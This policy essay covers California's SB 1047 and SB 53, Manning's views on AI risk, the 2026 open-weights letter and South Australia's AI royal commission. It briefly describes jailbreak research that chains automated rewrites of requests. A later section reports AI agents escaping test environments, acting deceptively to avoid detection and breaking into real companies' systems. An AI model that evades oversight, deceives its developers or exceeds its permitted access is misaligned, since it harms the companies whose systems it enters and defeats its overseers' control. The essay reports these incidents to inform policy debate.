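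The critics' best technical support came from the committee that was promoting the bill. Under the June draft, the original developer remained responsible for a covered model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the minimum needed to train one. The committee compared this threshold with the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to have an effect with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times fewer. The committee concluded that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

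Moving from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped, because a careful developer could now be wrong without breaking the law. Under another amendment, the final definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $340 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Legislators can hardly have intended this, since Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Meta's lawyers could not have relied on the gap, because the original release might still have "materially enabled" any harm the copy caused, and the bill directed courts to interpret it liberally.

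How much the liability would have deterred Meta from releasing a model's weights depends on what its tests found. If they showed that the model had no dangerous capabilities, even after determined fine-tuning, Meta could have published the weights with little risk of liability. If they showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, the bill was meant to make the developer withhold the weights. The liability would also have discouraged release when tests were inconclusive, because an open developer could not take the model back.

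Existing law already creates some of this risk. Brookings observes that negligence law requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 would have affected releases only to the extent that it went further. Its required written protocols, test records and audit reports would have gone somewhat further by making it much easier to prove that a developer knew of a danger. The bill would probably have added a deterrent, but a smaller one than Meta suggested.

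Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor listed first on the veto letter, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six already came from China. Newsom vetoed the bill, and by late 2025 Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones anyway, according to a count by Meinhardt and colleagues. Passing the bill might have sped this up.

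### Who lobbied against the bill

Some opponents called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture. Shivani Mitra, listed on the veto letter as chief executive of the start-up Nous Research, attributed the bill to "powerful monopolies". Fortune (2024) reported the milder claim that the bill could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies.

The largest companies opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not expect to benefit from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that mobilised against it. Much like Ng, they argued that it regulated the development of models instead of their harmful use. OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to Wiener "OPPOSE" and said that it supported federal regulation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition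 to AI Bill*.

Meta had an obvious reason to oppose the bill, since it gave its best models away. OpenAI and Google mostly sold access to closed models and stood to gain customers if Meta stopped releasing its models, but they also opposed the bill. This is strong evidence against the idea that the incumbents designed it to shut out competitors. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies supported the bill, though not on behalf of their employers.

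Anthropic is a partial exception. It offered to support the bill in return for amendments and obtained several. The enforcement amendment benefited every covered developer, including Anthropic. If this was capture, it was the kind Ryan Calo had expected in 2023 rather than the kind Ng feared.

A rule can still help incumbents that dislike it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (2024), published by Wiener's office, quoted him as saying that the bill codified commitments the largest companies had already made. Those companies would already have had safety teams, while a newcomer training its first $100 million model would have had to build one. That advantage is modest over a newcomer that can raise $100 million, and the threshold exempted everyone else. The bill put start-ups at risk mainly through its effect on the free models they built on, which depended on the unanswered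 question about releases.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. Lemley had made much the same objection with the example of an AI that writes poetry.

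The second complaint is close to what Ng and Ganguli had been asking for, but the first goes against it. The threshold kept universities and start-ups out of the bill, and a law that also covered small models with dangerous capabilities could have reached them. Newsom did not mention open models.

He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

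Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, writing that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. Newsom announced a study of the risks and capabilities of leading models, and West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) named Li among the academics who would lead it. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53.

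## Manning's 2025 safety talk, the open-model dispute of 2026 and the South Australian inquiry

Manning's fullest known statement about AI risk is a talk he gave in Singapore on 23 April 2025, "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) gives the title and date, but the list on Manning's website, *A few talks by Christopher Manning*, has no slides or video of it. The only detailed account is the notes an attendee posted online, so the wording and some of the emphasis may be the attendee's. Manning's own slides are available for a keynote that covered some of the same ground, given at a Stanford workshop on 13–14 February 2025 (Stanford Linguistics, *Look Who's Talking*).

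### Three groups of risk

According to the notes, Manning's example of careless building was a speech in Paris by the American vice-president, JD Vance, who promised that the government would not hinder AI. His example of paralysing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027. He then sorted the risks into harms that developers can reduce by changing the model, damage to social stability, and "science fiction" or existential risks.

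Developers mostly deal with the first group by training models to refuse harmful requests. Manning described research in which a program applies one kind of rewriting after another to a request until the model answers. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 kinds of rewriting, chains of four give 160,000 versions of one request. He reportedly concluded that models may never be fully safe in this sense, that it is enough to make ordinary users less likely to see harmful output, and that society controls harm better downstream. Percy Liang had argued for downstream controls in 2024.

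That standard is sensible for offensive text but poor for weapons, where one determined user matters more than a million ordinary ones.

Manning thought the second group deserved much more attention than it was getting. He argued that owners of capital earn a higher return as AI does more of the work, and cited the economist Thomas Piketty's point that wealth becomes more concentrated when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. If an investor earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it while the economy grows by 2%, after 30 years the fortune is 2.4 times as large relative to the economy. If AI raises the return to 7% and growth stays the same, it is 4.2 times as large. Manning expected job losses and inequality on this scale to cause unrest and even violence. The conclusion is less certain if AI also speeds up growth, and Manning had been more cautious in February. In *Large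 Language Models in 2025* (Manning, 2025), he warned of large-scale job loss but added that it was hard to predict and that people had been claiming the same for hundreds of years.

This worry is not an argument for open models in particular, because a free model can replace a worker as easily as an expensive one, and probably sooner.

On the third group, Manning said that a "singularity" would not come in that decade or the next and might never come. If it did, he expected a gradual process over decades. In 2023, according to a profile by Buteau, he had called confident predictions that AI would surpass people at almost every task by 2030 "irrational exuberance". But in Singapore he criticised people who underestimate language models as well as executives who treat test scores as real-world results, and he ended his February slides by telling the audience that AI will probably be bigger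 than they think.

### How the forecast bears on early rules

Anyone who calls an AI law premature assumes that legislators will have time to write a better one later. If general intelligence is decades away, waiting a few years does little harm and brings better evidence. But if it is two years away, waiting could use up all the available time, since California took more than a year and a half after SB 1047 was introduced to enact a narrower law. Manning is not known to have made this argument, but his forecast would support it.

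The forecast looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did when he made it. Manning's February slides listed breakthroughs that AI still needed, including better planning and "deliberate, novel reasoning". In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematics problem open since 1991. AI agents have also carried out long, coordinated plans that their developers did not want. Other items on the list, such as using less electricity and learning from less data, concern efficiency, and a model can be dangerous without them.

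Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will surpass human experts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, said in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Manning's view is therefore still respectable, but a legislature that relied on it would risk being wrong on a question that forecasters have not settled.

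Some dangers also do not depend on a singularity. In his February slides, Manning acknowledged that agents, AI systems that act on their own through other software, increase the chance of accidents and malicious use. He found reassurance in humanity's "ample experience" of controlling things more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. But people control corporations largely through law, including rules on audits, disclosure and liability, so the comparison supports regulating AI more than waiting.

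### SB 53

California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, sets out its main duties. The largest AI companies must publish their safety and security protocols and their risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. The law protects employees who reveal serious risks. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system. It also revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

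After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, helped to lead the expert group he convened, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. The group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill, so it does not show that Li supported SB 53. It concluded that evidence of some serious risks, including AI helping novices with biological and chemical weapons, had grown since its March draft. Clark Barrett, another Stanford computer scientist and co-director of the university's Center for AI Safety, called SB 53 "a positive step". Manning is not among the supporters whom Wiener's office quoted.

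For a company that releases its weights, SB 53 is much easier to comply with than SB 1047 would have been. Under SB 53, the company can publish a protocol and report the results of its own tests without controlling anyone else's copies. SB 1047 would have required it to consider, before release, what others might do with altered versions.

There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has reduced open releases. In June 2026, Nvidia, a Californian company, released the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. One release can't show whether other companies held models back, and Nvidia has an unusual incentive to give models away because it sells the chips people need to run them. Still, the release suggests that the details of a law matter more to open developers than how early it comes.

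### The open-weights letter

By the summer of 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open models yet, close to the best American models and cheaper. Leading American companies that published weights trailed them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of model intelligence, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model.

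The American government had meanwhile become more willing to intervene. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take offline its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models were back online on 1 July, according to Lawfare. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered extending this kind of scrutiny to Chinese open models.

Twenty-five companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July, warning Washington against "premature restrictions". Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier and uploaded its weights three days after the letter. Fortune (2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft as the coalition's leaders, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave it most of its publicity by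 sharing it in his first post on X.

The letter compared restrictions on open weights to the restrictions on open-source software that some people feared in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026). It also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Open-source software is valuable partly because anyone can read the code and find its faults, but a model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can yet interpret most of what they do.

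| When | Who had signed |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2026 | 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation |
| 25–26 July | More companies, including Google and OpenAI |
| By 2 August | 235 companies, including Amazon and Y Combinator |

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* presented the first list of signatories as a break with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known sellers of closed models. OpenAI signed a weekend later. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported on 27 July that Anthropic had still not signed. Selling closed models can't fully explain Anthropic's absence, because Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and did sign.

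Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the model developers on the first list already published weights. The interests of Google and OpenAI are less obvious, and signing was a small commitment because the letter did not oblige anyone to release anything. Even so, their support makes it harder to argue that the large closed companies all wanted to restrict open competitors. That suspicion persists in Stokel-Walker's (2026) *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which connected the American laboratories' warnings about risk with the business they were losing to cheaper Chinese models.

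Manning has made no known comment on the letter. Its signatories were companies and organisations, so the absence of his name does not indicate his opinion. His closest statement of a position is in his February 2025 slides. He wrote that American companies were at most six months ahead, and argued that the United States was more likely to keep a long-term lead by supporting universities, engineers and open software "than by trying to lock up 'frontier' AI within a few companies".

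This is Manning's clearest statement on AI policy in his own words. His argument is about national strategy, and it would count against export controls and secrecy as much as against safety laws. It does not address what a government should do if an open model turns out to be dangerous.

In 2024, critics of SB 1047 worried that American companies would stop publishing weights. By 2026, university laboratories that wanted the strongest published weights had to get them from China, so a ban on using Chinese models would have hurt them directly. It would also have done little to stop criminals, who could download the same files elsewhere.

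### Landay's objection to open weights

James Landay, the director of Stanford HAI, agreed with the instinct behind the letter but thought it asked for too little. He said that weights let people run a model on their own machines but do not show them what its developers trained it on or why it behaves as it does. He called releasing only the weights "open distribution". HAI's standard for an open model is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

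Landay gave examples of research that can't be done with a model's weights alone. Without knowing what the training data was, researchers can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly it represents different groups of people. They also can't test a new architecture at large scale by downloading a finished model. Landay wanted universities to build leading systems themselves, on longer timescales than a product cycle, rather than depend on companies.

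Direct Preference Optimization is a partial counterexample, because it did not need the models' original training data. But Landay is right that a law protecting the release of weights would still leave researchers unable to do much of AI science. Manning had joined him in calling for open data in their October 2025 article.

Money is another obstacle. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 30 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Fine-tuning the whole model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which would require 480 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $23,000 a day. Cheaper methods train only small added components, but a researcher who wants to change the whole model needs a cluster as well as permission to download the model. CalCompute would help that researcher more than the absence of a safety law would.

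Landay also concluded from the order against Anthropic that a government can cut people off overnight from a closed model they rely on, and he expected governments to use this power in trade disputes. His warning is fair, but a regulator would want the same power over a model that really was dangerous.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2023 and 2024, critics of early rules could say that the worst dangers were speculative. That argument became harder to make in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports that hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period, seemed aware that people might detect them, and took deceptive measures.

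Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, and Meta confirmed an incident of its own.

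The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were closed. Restricting the publication of weights would have prevented none of those incidents, because the harm happened while the companies still had full control of the models. Simply requiring more testing would not have helped either, because the incidents happened during tests. Rules on how companies isolate and monitor models during tests would have been more useful. SB 53's reporting duty might also have been more useful, since it covers a model that deceives its developer about safety controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

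This supports the critics' complaint that rules aimed at release can miss the danger, but undermines the idea that rules in general were premature. Three Stanford academics discussed the OpenAI incident at an HAI event in September. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was most worried by the deception and saw "genuine cause for concern". Surya Ganguli, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said that monitoring would become more important as groups of models grew more complicated. His two views are consistent, because a company can monitor its own agents without any restriction on what it publishes.

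The incidents also make open release look riskier than it did in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their models once they discovered the problem. If Manning was right that the leaders are only about six months ahead, open-weight models will soon be able to do the same things, if they can't already. People will then run them without a company monitoring their use, and some will want to use them to break into other people's systems. No incident here involved attackers using downloaded weights, so none directly refutes Kapoor and colleagues' finding in early 2024 that the marginal risk in cybersecurity was low. But their assumption about the balance between attack and defence now needs fresh evidence, which a developer should have before publishing a model that is good at hacking.

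### The South Australian royal commission

On 1 October 2026 South Australia appointed Manning to its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, a public inquiry that makes recommendations to the government but cannot pass laws. The Government of South Australia (2026) named the economist and former judge Iain Ross as chair and Kate Pounder, the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, as the third commissioner.

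According to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026), the commissioners' terms of reference include identifying "policy, legislative and regulatory frameworks" that encourage safe and responsible AI. The terms also cover productivity, education, the effects on employment, and trust in democracy. The commissioners must consider practical steps for the short to medium term. Data centres are outside the inquiry's scope. Information Age reports that the inquiry is expected to cost up to $3 million.

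The premier, Peter Malinauskas, does not seem to want an argument for delaying regulation. SBS News quotes him contrasting an industry that evolves "unregulated and unchecked" with one that puts people first. His government has said that the inquiry will not delay any state rules on AI. But it also wants investment, and recently signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore research and training in the state. Pounder has worked with OpenAI and Manning has commercial roles in AI, so the commission will need to handle its members' interests openly.

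The inquiry is closer to Manning's concerns than a dispute about model weights would be. A state government can do little about what Moonshot or OpenAI releases, but it can decide how schools, hospitals and public offices use AI and how to help people who lose their jobs. Manning reportedly emphasised such downstream controls and social problems in Singapore.

Manning has made no known public statement about regulation since his appointment, and the government's announcement does not quote him. The commission must deliver its final report by 1 July 2027.
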